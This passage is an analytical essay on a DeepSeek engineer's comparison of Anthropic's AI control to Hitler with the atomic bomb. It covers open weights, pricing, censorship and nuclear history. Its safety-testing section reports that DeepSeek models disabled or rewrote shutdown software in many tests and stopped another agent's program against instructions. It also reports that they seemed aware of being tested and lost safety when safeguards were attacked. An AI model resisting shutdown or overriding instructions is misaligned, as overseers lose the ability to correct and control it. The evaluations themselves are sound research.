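A state with permanent control would be more dangerous than a company in one respect, because it already has soldiers, police and prisons. Voters and judges can restrain a democratic state, as the California court did. But a government whose AI had replaced its soldiers and officials would depend less on anyone's consent and could ignore a court more easily. The Chinese state already has fewer restraints, with no competitive national elections or independent courts, and at least one of its offices uses AI to investigate religious believers on a large scale. Amodei has good reason to fear Chinese control more than he fears his own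 company's, but that does little to show that Anthropic's control would be safe.

Control by another American company would be no better, and the four premises give no reason to fear Anthropic more than OpenAI. OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed and face the same commercial pressures and the same government. Axios reports that in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to.

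Unlike Anthropic, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it can't monopolise the models it has released, whatever its motives. But it could stop publishing once it had the best model in the world, when it would gain the most from keeping the weights private. In an unconfirmed transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang says that the founders acted out of goodwill towards the world and not to make as much money as possible, and that other temptations appeared once the stakes grew. He also says that a shared vision holds the company together, and that nobody has ever written it down.

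Even if Liang kept to that vision, the decision might not be his. The US government took only three days to decide that Fable 5 was too powerful for foreigners to use. If DeepSeek built a model much stronger than any American one, the Chinese government could tell it to keep the weights in China.

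## Open and cheap AI as the remedy

In only a few lines of his essay, Liu argues that the most advanced AI should go to everyone "in an open and cheap way", in Zhang's translation, and that DeepSeek's open releases may pull the world back a little from the future where a few companies control most resources. In the full text, which Long reprints, he worries that people will be trapped because they will need the strongest AI to rise in society and only a tiny minority will have it.

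Others contrasted open Chinese AI with closed American AI before Liu did. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates a commentary in which the editors of the Beijing Cultural Review set America's "runaway tech capital" against DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach. Liu's version is less ideological and easier to test, because it depends on what DeepSeek gives away and what people can do with it.

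### What "open" can mean

People use "open" for at least four things, and a developer can offer one without the others:

- **Low price.** A model can be cheap to use even if nobody outside the company ever sees its weights.
- **A public service.** Anyone can sign up and use the model on the developer's computers, as most of the world can with Claude.
- **Downloadable weights.** Users can run the model on their own machines, change it and keep it if the developer closes down.
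- **A published training method.** Outsiders know enough about the data, code and procedure to build a similar model themselves.

V4.1 Flash is cheap, anyone can use it through DeepSeek's service, and its weights are free to download. Its training method is only partly public. DeepSeek's launch page links to the weights and a technical report explaining the design, but not to the training data. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that when the company updated the older V4 Flash in July, it did not disclose the data or how it had changed the fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. So another laboratory can use V4.1 Flash and borrow its ideas, but would struggle to rebuild it.

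DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, as Franzen (2026) notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. It doesn't prohibit any particular use, including surveillance or weapons work. DeepSeek could choose a stricter licence for its next model, but it would be very hard to withdraw the permission it has given for this one.

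### What the models cost

Developers charge by the token, at one rate for the text a model reads and a higher rate for the text it writes. DeepSeek charges double during Chinese office hours. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The V4.1 prices come from Franzen, the V4 Pro prices from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the American prices from AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026).

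| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | September 2026 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | September 2026 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | early September 2026 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 5 | 30 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | 15 (probably 5) | 75 (probably 25) |

AI Central's figures for Claude are probably out of date, because Anthropic had cut its Opus prices to $5 and $25 in November 2025. Both American companies have since released stronger models, whose prices may differ. DeepSeek's V4.1 prices were unchanged in mid-October, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026).

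An AI agent working on a program might read 10 million tokens and write 100,000. On V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates, the reading costs $1.50 and the writing 6 cents, or $1.56 in total. The same job costs $53 on GPT-5.5, about 34 times as much. On Claude Opus 4.7 it costs $52.50 at the lower price and $157.50 at the higher one.

Agents reread much of the same text, and DeepSeek charges 0.3 cents per million tokens for input still in its cache. If 7 million of the 10 million tokens were cached, the DeepSeek bill would fall to 53 cents. The OpenAI bill would fall to $21.50 if OpenAI charged a tenth of its normal rate for cached text, which is still about 40 times as much.

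Cheap tokens don't always make a finished job cheap, because a model may need several attempts. If V4.1 needed three, the uncached job would cost $4.68, which is still a bargain, but it would fail on some hard problems however often it tried. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell smaller, cheaper models. AI Central reports that when CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar price and ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. That advantage is real but much smaller than the comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests.

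DeepSeek's prices can also go up. At the end of July, V4 Flash cost 28 cents per million tokens of output. By 8 September the off-peak price was 66 cents. A cut that took effect with V4.1 two days later lowered it to 60 cents, still more than twice the July price. DeepSeek reserves the right on its price page to change prices at any time.

Open weights protect users better than low prices do. Several other companies run V4.1 Flash on their own machines and sell access to it. One of them, Luminal, charges 10 per cent less than DeepSeek's off-peak rates, according to Merge's price list. If DeepSeek raised its prices steeply, customers could move to another host and keep the same model.

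### Who can run the weights

Few people can run V4.1 themselves. Only 16 billion of its parameters are active for each token, but the computer has to hold all 552 billion, as 송 points out. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, lists the 284-billion-parameter V4 Flash as a 160-gigabyte download. At the same ratio, V4.1 Flash would take about 310 gigabytes, even without its separate lookup memory, while a good laptop has 32 gigabytes of RAM.

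The larger models need even more memory. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the August version of V4 Pro as 893 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory would take seven of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each.

Still, people can benefit from open weights without running the models themselves, much as they benefit from a generic medicine without owning a factory. A university, a hospital group or a small country could afford the machines, and everyone else can choose among competing hosts. This matters particularly for DeepSeek, which has too few chips. When V4 came out in April, Chris McGuire wrote for CFR that the company admitted it could not serve V4 Pro to most customers. Foreign hosts with better access to chips can serve those customers.

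The models do reach a lot of users. In the week after its release on 17 October, the updated V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so this is a poor measure of the whole market, but it does show that DeepSeek's models are heavily used.

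### Will DeepSeek keep its best models open?

DeepSeek isn't obliged to publish its next model. The Chinese government might object, and investors who pay a high price for the company may well question why it gives away its main product. Yicai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026) reports that Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round. It also describes market reports of a second round, which would raise 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion, and of a stock market listing in 2027. DeepSeek had not commented on these plans.

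Openness is currently good for DeepSeek's business. DoNews observes that Liu's ideals coincide perfectly with his employer's business model, which is to challenge closed models and monopoly by offering open models at low prices. A company in second place loses little by giving away its weights, and can win over developers who would otherwise pay the leader. Tencent seems comfortable with this too. Although Tencent has models of its own, its AI division welcomed V4.1 by saying that open source beats proprietary models.

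If DeepSeek changed its mind, people could still use the models it had already released for as long as they liked. But V4.1 would soon be outdated, and a free model from 2026 would be a poor defence against a company with the best model of 2030.

### Chinese law and censorship

DeepSeek answers to the Chinese state, and Liu's essay shows some of what that means. He cut short his description of communism because of the censors. In Long's copy, he also replaced one character with an asterisk in each of the words for "Hitler" and "atomic bomb", presumably to get past WeChat's filters. Having to write around censors makes his recommendation of a Chinese company as the guardian of open AI a little awkward.

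*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), a set of written answers to a committee of the House of Representatives, reported that DeepSeek's R1 consistently favoured the Chinese Communist Party. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is its head of policy, so he is hardly neutral, but the finding isn't surprising. Michael Horowitz, also writing for CFR, points out that many poorer countries choose between the tools they can afford, which have different values built in.

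Downloadable weights solve part of this problem. A company in Brazil can run V4.1 on its own servers, so its data never has to go to China. It can also retrain the model to discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid. Most users won't bother, and subtle bias is hard to find, let alone remove, but users of a closed Chinese model wouldn't have the option.

Someone who can retrain a model to remove its political censorship can also remove its refusal to help with a weapon.

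### What safety tests found

Anthropic tested R1 in 2025 and reported the results to Congress. Clark writes that in one test, the version released that May refused to answer 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists considered concerning. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Claude was clearly more careful, but it still answered about half of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with one representative's claim, made in a question, that Claude consistently refused such requests.

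Anthropic nevertheless concluded that R1 was not capable enough to create materially new risks to national security. Clark's main complaint was that a later model might have dangerous abilities, and DeepSeek had published no policy committing it to test for them.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested V4 Pro in April 2026. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier but the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI chose its tests in advance. V4 Pro did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not used in its own report, including one of hacking skill, according to NIST. These results concern ability and cost, and bear on safety only indirectly, in that a less able model can do less harm.

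Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on the October update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, without funding from DeepSeek. AsiaOne reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

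Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most useful of these evaluations for judging open weights, because it compares the model with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can put around it. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no say over the findings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under determined attempts to get past its safeguards. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

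The more reassuring results apply to DeepSeek's service, but a person who meant harm would download the weights and run the model without the guardrails, as anyone can.

In both studies the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour outside tests could be better or worse. Overall, Concordia found that the August V4 Pro was safer than its predecessor and that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

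This finding may not hold for V4.1 Flash. 송 reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the newer model scored 88.1 on the CyberGym cybersecurity test, ahead of V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for Anthropic's restrictions begins with the fact that developers make mistakes. Nobody knows everything a model can do when it is released, and if users later discover a dangerous ability, only a company that has kept the weights to itself can still act. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is should therefore choose a release it can reverse.

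The number of users makes this worse. If 10 million people have a model and one in a million wants to use it for mass killing, that is ten people. A guarded service that stops nine of them does a great deal of good, and narrow restrictions barely affect the other users. With open weights, all ten can keep an unguarded copy forever.

Giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos, makes sense as a defense against hacking, because programmers can often repair a flaw within days. Protecting people from a new disease is much harder. If a model could help an amateur start an epidemic, waiting a few months before publishing the weights would probably not be enough.

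Liu's case for openness relies on the same fact, that nobody can recall the weights. In June, customers around the world lost Fable 5 because of one letter from Washington, but a company running V4.1 on its own machines could not have lost it that way. Whoever can switch off a model to stop a terrorist can also switch it off to punish a critic or a foreign country, and people in China never had access to Claude. Even if Anthropic's present leaders deserve trust, their customers have no say in who succeeds them. This dependence becomes more dangerous as people use AI for more of their work.

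DeepSeek's defenders can also argue that withholding V4 Pro would have protected hardly anyone, because people who wanted to misuse an open model already had access to better ones. This is a good argument for releasing a model that trails other open models, but it fails for the first model with a new dangerous ability. Liu wants the *most advanced* AI to be open, which would sometimes include such a model.

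So each side is right about some models. Developers should publish a model's weights when its worst misuse is limited, because the gatekeeper's power is then the greater worry, but not when a single misuse could kill millions. Liu doesn't make this distinction, but Clark's answers to Congress leave room for it. When a representative asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licensing for open models, he did not call for licensing, and said that the government should be able to test open and closed models alike. CAISI and its British counterpart have since tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Outside testers like these would be better placed to decide which models are too dangerous to publish than Anthropic, which profits from keeping its weights private, or DeepSeek, which profits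 from giving them away.

### Following the frontier

Even a perfectly safe open model does not stop someone else from having a better one. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's own V4 paper placed the model three to six months behind the frontier. If people need the strongest AI to get ahead, as Liu thinks, a free but weaker model would not meet that need.

Liu probably overstates how much people need the best models. Horowitz argues that second-best models can be enormously valuable if they are cheap and open, because many users need a model that is good enough and quick to put to work. Someone running a small business may gain little from a model that is better at research mathematics. A good free model also limits what the leading developer can charge. Liu's remedy is therefore a strong one against the exclusion he fears.

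Open and cheap AI is a much weaker remedy against domination. If one company's AI began to improve so fast that nobody could keep up, a free copy of last year's model would not restrain that company. DeepSeek may also depend on the companies it is meant to restrain. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek distils Claude, some of what DeepSeek gives away came from a closed laboratory, and DeepSeek is unlikely to overtake Anthropic by copying it.

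Liu raises a related doubt himself. One of his worries about the future is whether power will matter more than technology or intelligence, a question he leaves open. If power does matter more, people who can download an excellent model but have no chips, money or political rights will still depend on people who have them.

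## Does the comparison with Hitler and the atomic bomb hold?

Liu's comparison fails mainly because it likens Anthropic to Hitler. The idea of Hitler having the first atomic bomb is frightening mostly because of who Hitler was, and Liu offers no evidence that Anthropic's leaders have anything like his aims. Other parts of the comparison hold up better, and some of the history Liu draws on supports him.

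The remark pairs four things from the 1940s with four from the present. Liu's conclusion follows only if the two things in each pair are alike in a particular respect.

| In the 1940s | In the remark | What must be alike |
|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb | The most advanced AI, or AGI | Whoever has it can force their will on those who don't |
| Hitler | Anthropic | The holder would do terrible harm with it, and nobody could stop them |
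| The Allies | Presumably everyone else | The world would be much safer if they had it instead |
| Getting the bomb first | Controlling the AI, perhaps forever | The holder can do the harm before others catch up |

Liu doesn't say who takes the Allies' place in his comparison, but presumably it is everyone, since he wants everyone to have the best AI. But the Allies responded to the threat of a German bomb by working in secret and trying to finish first, not by publishing the design. That is closer to what Amodei recommends for democracies than to anything Liu wants. The comparison also conflicts with Liu's own proposal, because giving everyone the most advanced AI would be reckless if it were much like an atomic bomb.

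The comparison could still be coherent if AI resembles the bomb only while one party has it, because once many do, people can use AI to protect themselves as well as to attack. That may be true of many uses of AI, but the history of the bomb is no evidence for it.

### The fear of a German bomb

In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, Einstein (1939) mentioned two signs that Germany was interested in uranium. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American research.

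This was weak evidence, but Einstein was right to take it seriously. If Germany had been ahead, waiting for proof could have been disastrous. The same reasoning supports Liu's argument, because by the time anyone could prove that a company had permanent control of the most advanced AI, it would be too late to do much about it.

The fear was largely mistaken, however. In *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history of the German programme, Reed (2025) concludes that the Germans "came nowhere close" to a weapon. Between autumn 1941 and mid-1942, the Germans decided that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war and gave the work a lower priority, while the Allies expanded their programme because they thought a bomb might decide a long war.

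The Deutsches Museum in Munich gives the Germans a little more credit, saying they came close to separating uranium isotopes and building a working reactor. But these were early steps. After the Americans had a reactor running in December 1942, they still needed more than two and a half years and enormous factories to build a bomb. When ten captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were secretly recording them, Werner Heisenberg suggested that the news came from "some dilettante in America".

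In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker argues that the German programme mattered because of how others perceived it. He finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German one, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American example. On his account, people who feared that Hitler would get the bomb built it themselves and began an arms race.

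That should worry anyone who joins a race because he distrusts the leader. An AI company that hurries to stop Anthropic from controlling AI may help create the dangerous AI it feared. The same warning applies to Amodei, whose company builds frontier models partly so that China will not lead. The DeepSeek developer and Amodei may both be right about their rivals, as Einstein was about Hitler, but the Allies still misjudged how close Hitler was to a bomb.

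### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt he was helping to betray an ally.

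Towards the end of that year it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, had a thick file of spying allegations against him. He conceded that they were worthless but insisted that Rotblat not reveal why he was leaving, so the official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

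Groves' comment is some of the best evidence for Liu's comparison. Many of the scientists had decent intentions, but those did not bind the people who would control the bomb, and the sincerity of Anthropic's founders would not bind their successors either.

Rotblat's example is less comfortable for Liu as an employee. Rotblat left the bomb project when his reason for joining no longer held. Liu says he stays at DeepSeek because it makes powerful AI and gives it away, so his reason would no longer hold if DeepSeek began keeping its best models to itself. Even then, he might find it hard to leave. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious as scientists to see whether the calculations would come true. Liu's delight in beating his own records is similar to that curiosity. Other colleagues hoped the bomb would save American lives by shortening the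 war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### Four years of American monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. That period helps test Liu's remark because it shows what happened when someone other than Hitler got the bomb first.

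The monopoly was less powerful than it sounds. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly chapter on the period, the Americans had 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until the middle of 1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. In a practice attack in late 1948, no aircrew hit its target, and half of the simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away.

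The bomb also didn't give the Americans their way everywhere. In June 1948, more than a year before it had its own bomb, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months whatever the United States did. Still, the Soviets were careful. They withdrew from Iran in 1946, dropped their demands on Turkey, and ended the Berlin blockade after the Western airlift succeeded. The chapter attributes this caution partly to the American bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking during the Berlin crisis.

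Few people knew how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin described forecasts that ranged from two years to never. Groves settled on 20 years, partly because he had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, shows that American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Analysts repeated that estimate on 20 September 1949, although the Soviets had already tested a bomb on 29 August.

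When President Truman announced the Soviet test, he pointed out that the American, British and Canadian governments had declared in November 1945 that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. His statement again called for effective international control (Truman Library, 1949). Liu doesn't consider international control, which is a third option besides one owner and an owner on every street.

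Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its bomb. Gordin thinks historians have overstated the role of espionage, because the Americans published a great deal themselves, including an official history of the project released before the war ended. AI developers who are behind learn from the leader in much the same ways. This history is therefore evidence against the idea that being first leads to permanent control. The evidence is limited, though, because AI may help its owner design better AI, while an atomic bomb did not help its owner design a better bomb.

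The American monopoly ended because Stalin got the bomb, not because of openness, which also complicates Liu's argument. Within five months, Truman had ordered an all-out effort to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Burr adds that the Soviet test emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South. The Soviet bomb did restrain the United States, as Soviet physicists said they had intended, but it also created a second danger.

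### How much of the horror is Hitler's

The United States used the atomic bomb as soon as it had one, destroying two cities in Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. That grim record should trouble anyone who thinks good intentions make a monopoly safe. But the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, and within a few years West Germany and Japan were governing themselves. Few people believe Hitler would have been as restrained with the same monopoly.

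If the bomb would have done so much more damage in Hitler's hands than in someone else's, then much of the seriousness Liu attributes to Anthropic's control of AI comes from the choice of Hitler. A defender of the comparison has to show either that Anthropic would behave rather like Hitler, or that permanent control of advanced AI would be so much worse than the bomb that even a much better owner could cause as great a catastrophe.

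There is no case for comparing Anthropic to Hitler. By the time of Einstein's letter, Hitler had already broken up Czechoslovakia, and a month later he invaded Poland. His aims were already known, and the world later learned of his crimes. Walker quotes Karl Wirtz, one of the scientists at Farm Hall, telling the others that the SS had shot the top class of a girls' school in Poland as part of wiping out the Polish intelligentsia. Anthropic has downloaded pirated books, quarrelled with the Pentagon and campaigned against chip sales to China, none of which suggests that it wants to conquer or kill anybody.

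Hitler had also removed almost everyone who could overrule him, while courts and governments can still overrule Anthropic. And Germany was at war, so it would already have had targets for a bomb finished in 1944.

The bomb and AI also differ in how they are used. An atomic bomb is a weapon that only governments have any use for. Advanced AI is a general-purpose product that people, including DeepSeek's engineers, already use for ordinary work. But general use creates a kind of power that the bomb never gave, because nobody needed the bomb to do their job. A company whose AI ran offices, laboratories and power stations could do great damage by threatening to switch it off.

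### The best defence of the remark

A defender should therefore base the comparison on consequences, as SecurityLab did. On this reading, if one company had decisive power and nobody could take it away, the results could be as bad as if Hitler had gotten the bomb.

As a rough calculation, suppose that Hitler, with the only atomic bombs, would certainly have used them to dominate other countries, and that Anthropic, with permanent control of the most advanced AI, would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing something similar. Anthropic's control would then be as serious as Hitler's monopoly on the bomb only if the domination it might lead to were at least 20 times as bad. It could be, because Hitler was 50 when the war began and would have died eventually, his subjects could have rebelled, and the Americans would probably have built a bomb within a few years. Permanent control would, by definition,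 have no such end, and it could cover the whole world.

So the comparison can be defended if "control" means permanent control, but that condition is far from being met. Even then, its defenders have to estimate the chance that Anthropic would abuse its power, and Liu offers no basis for an estimate. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the outcome would have to be 1,000 times as bad for the comparison to hold.

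Accountability is the stronger part of the defence. A company that can be sued, regulated and abandoned by its customers is accountable, but mainly to Americans and to the people it chooses to serve. Liu can't vote in the United States, and Anthropic won't sell to him. Americans in the late 1940s mostly trusted their government with the bomb, though they were anxious about how long the monopoly would last. Gordin writes that Soviet scientists had lived through the destruction of most of their major cities and were in agony at the thought of its happening again. All they knew for certain was that the Americans had used the bomb on an enemy who didn't have one. They couldn't reasonably be expected to rely on Truman's good character, and expecting an engineer in Hangzhou to rely on Amodei's is not much more reasonable.

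Their answer, unfortunately, was to give the bomb to Stalin. Gordin finds almost no moral doubt about this in their memoirs and letters. The Americans had already built a bomb, so the scientists no longer asked whether anyone should. Most of these reflections date from after Stalin's death, when it was safer to write about him and easier to present their own motives favorably. Still, the reasoning is uncomfortably close to Liu's explanation of why he keeps working, and it allowed able and decent people to arm a mass murderer without much thought. DeepSeek is not a Soviet weapons laboratory, and it publishes its models, but distrust of Anthropic is a poor reason to stop questioning DeepSeek, particularly since DeepSeek answers to an authoritarian government.

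### Argument or insult

The philosopher Leo Strauss coined the phrase *reductio ad Hitlerum* in the early 1950s for the mistake of rejecting a view because Hitler shared it. For example, Hitler disapproved of smoking, but his disapproval is not evidence for or against it. Fallacy Files' *The Hitler Card* gives the general form as the argument that a person who accepts an idea Hitler accepted is therefore as bad as Hitler. Using this argument against a person is a form of abuse, since few people want to be associated with Hitler.

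Liu doesn't commit this fallacy in its plain form. He would have if he had argued that Anthropic is like Hitler because Hitler wanted the most powerful technology first and Anthropic does too. That argument would also have condemned the Allies, who wanted the bomb first and got it.

A comparison with the Nazis can avoid the fallacy and still be a bad argument. It is an argument when it names a respect in which two things are alike, they are in fact alike in that respect, and the conclusion depends on that likeness. If the conclusion depends instead on people's other feelings about Hitler, the comparison is an insult. One way to tell is to replace Hitler with somebody else who fits the stated description and see how much of the argument remains.

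Walker quotes Heisenberg, for example, complaining at Farm Hall about "these American Heydrichs and Kaltenbrunners", officials who wanted to keep the German scientists locked up. Reinhard Heydrich and Ernst Kaltenbrunner were SS leaders who helped direct mass murder. The officials resembled them only in detaining people, as any prison governor does, and Heisenberg's underlying complaint was that he wanted to go home.

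Liu's remark holds up somewhat better if Truman replaces Hitler. It then means that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as the United States getting the bomb before everyone else. That is still a strong claim, and many people in Moscow in 1945 would have found the American lead alarming, but it no longer describes one of the worst things that could have happened in the twentieth century. The argument about the danger of unaccountable power still applies without the claim that Anthropic's control would be "no less than" Hitler with the bomb. That comparison, which is the part of the remark that spread, adds an insult to the argument.

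The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Statement Regarding the Museum's Position on Holocaust Analogies* rejects all analogies between the Holocaust and other events. In 2019, the scholars who signed *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum* in the New York Review of Books asked for a retraction. In the part that the History News Network reprints, they object that the museum's position makes learning from the past "almost impossible". The scholars have the better case, since nobody can learn from a disaster without comparing anything to it. But they were defending careful comparison, and Liu's single sentence isn't careful. It is also about the bomb, not the Holocaust, though Hitler's name brings the Holocaust to mind, which is part of why Zhang objects to it on moral grounds.

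The American lawyer Mike Godwin is known for the joke that any online discussion will produce a comparison with the Nazis if it goes on long enough. People often cite the joke, known as "Godwin's law", to declare a discussion over. According to the R Street Institute's *The Unbearable Lightness of Donald Trump; or, Trump is Hitler*, Godwin meant it to make people examine such comparisons critically, so that they neither obscure the subject nor make light of what the Nazis did. By that standard, the right response to Liu is to ask what he meant, because his two sentences on Anthropic largely don't explain it.

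### Amodei's nuclear weapons for North Korea

Amodei had made his own nuclear comparison eight months earlier, when John Micklethwait of Bloomberg asked him at the World Economic Forum in Davos about Washington's moves to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), published on 20 January, quotes his reply: "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

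TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* includes the rest of the sentence, "and bragging that Boeing made the casings". The American Bazaar prints "bragging that" in brackets, so its reporter may have filled in a word or two that were hard to hear, but the outlets agree on the important part.

Amodei and Liu both hedged their comparisons, and published reports left the hedges out. Amodei said "a bit like", but Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he had "equated" the two.

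The comparison holds only if advanced chips give their buyer something like the power of nuclear weapons, China is about as dangerous a buyer as North Korea, and the sale provides something China could not soon get otherwise. Amodei had arguments for the first and third conditions. According to The American Bazaar, he described AI models as "essentially cognition" and asked people to imagine 100 million people, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, under the control of one country. If chips can produce that, they are obviously important militarily. He also thought the United States was many years ahead in making chips, which supports the third condition.

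The first comparison is still weak for the chips on sale. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is complete when it arrives, an H200 needs a data centre, a model and people who know how to use both. Most of its work might be answering customers' questions or finding bugs. China was also not far behind in models. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind said at the same meeting that Chinese technology was only months behind.

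Selling uranium to a rival would have made a better comparison. Uranium has peaceful uses, and it becomes a weapon only after a great deal of further work. Gordin calls it the one real bottleneck in making a bomb, and argues that governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should control the material because they can't control the knowledge. Amodei's case for controlling chips is very similar. Gordin also mentions Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The offer was partly meant to discourage them from building bombs, but he judges that it had the opposite effect. This gives Amodei some support against people who say that selling China chips will keep it dependent and harmless.

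North Korea plays the same role in Amodei's comparison as Hitler does in Liu's. It is a small, isolated dictatorship that most people regard as reckless, while China is an enormous trading power that has had nuclear weapons since 1964 without using them. If North Korea is replaced by an ordinary rival, Amodei still has a respectable argument that the sale is unwise, but not that it is "crazy". He does better than Liu on the test, because he gave reasons in the same interview and had set them out at length the year before, and because North Korea's government is a less extreme choice than Hitler. But Liu can be forgiven more exaggeration, since he is an engineer who was writing on his own blog, while Amodei was the head of a company with a commercial interest in the policy, speaking to an audience that could change it.

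Amodei's comparison also lends some support to Liu's. If the chips are like nuclear weapons because of the AI that could run on them, then a company that runs the best AI on many of those chips also has something like nuclear weapons. Amodei's 100 million geniuses might well be working in Anthropic's data centre.

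## How readers, the press and the two companies responded

Most of Liu's Chinese readers took his side, and a great many wanted to talk about Anthropic. Chinese journalists were more interested in the theme of a craftsman losing his craft. The most thorough response from abroad was Zhang's article for ChinaTalk on 18 September. DeepSeek had not commented by then.

### Readers in China

Liu published his follow-up note, which Huxiu reprinted, less than two days after the essay. By then the essay had well over 100,000 reads on WeChat and had reached first place on the hot list of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. It isn't clear which part drew readers. Park credits the criticism of Anthropic. Zheng thinks AI was already taking the satisfying parts of many people's work, but that this became a public topic only when someone at the very top of his field described it.

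The attention surprised Liu, who complained in the note that plenty of readers shared his nostalgia but most had focused on the last part of the essay. He thought the top-ranked answers on Zhihu were decent and showed that people there could read. On WeChat, many commenters were comparing Anthropic's attitude to openness with DeepSeek's. On Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing photos, videos and short posts, some were already calling the essay DeepSeek's counterattack on Anthropic. On foreign sites, the word "communism" had set off political arguments and personal attacks.

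Liu had a motive for saying so, because he wanted people to stop discussing Anthropic. But Zhang also found many comments about the company, and described the tone on Zhihu, on Xiaohongshu and under the essay itself as "overwhelmingly supportive". Some commenters praised DeepSeek as the company most committed to "an inclusive vision". Others were tired of Amodei's warnings about AI, or accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "wantonly destroying all that is beautiful". That last phrase may echo the English sentence that ends Liu's essay, "May all the beauty be blessed."

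A few commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". These insults go further than Liu's comparison because they describe the company as it is, while Liu admitted he was exaggerating and was talking about something Anthropic might one day control.

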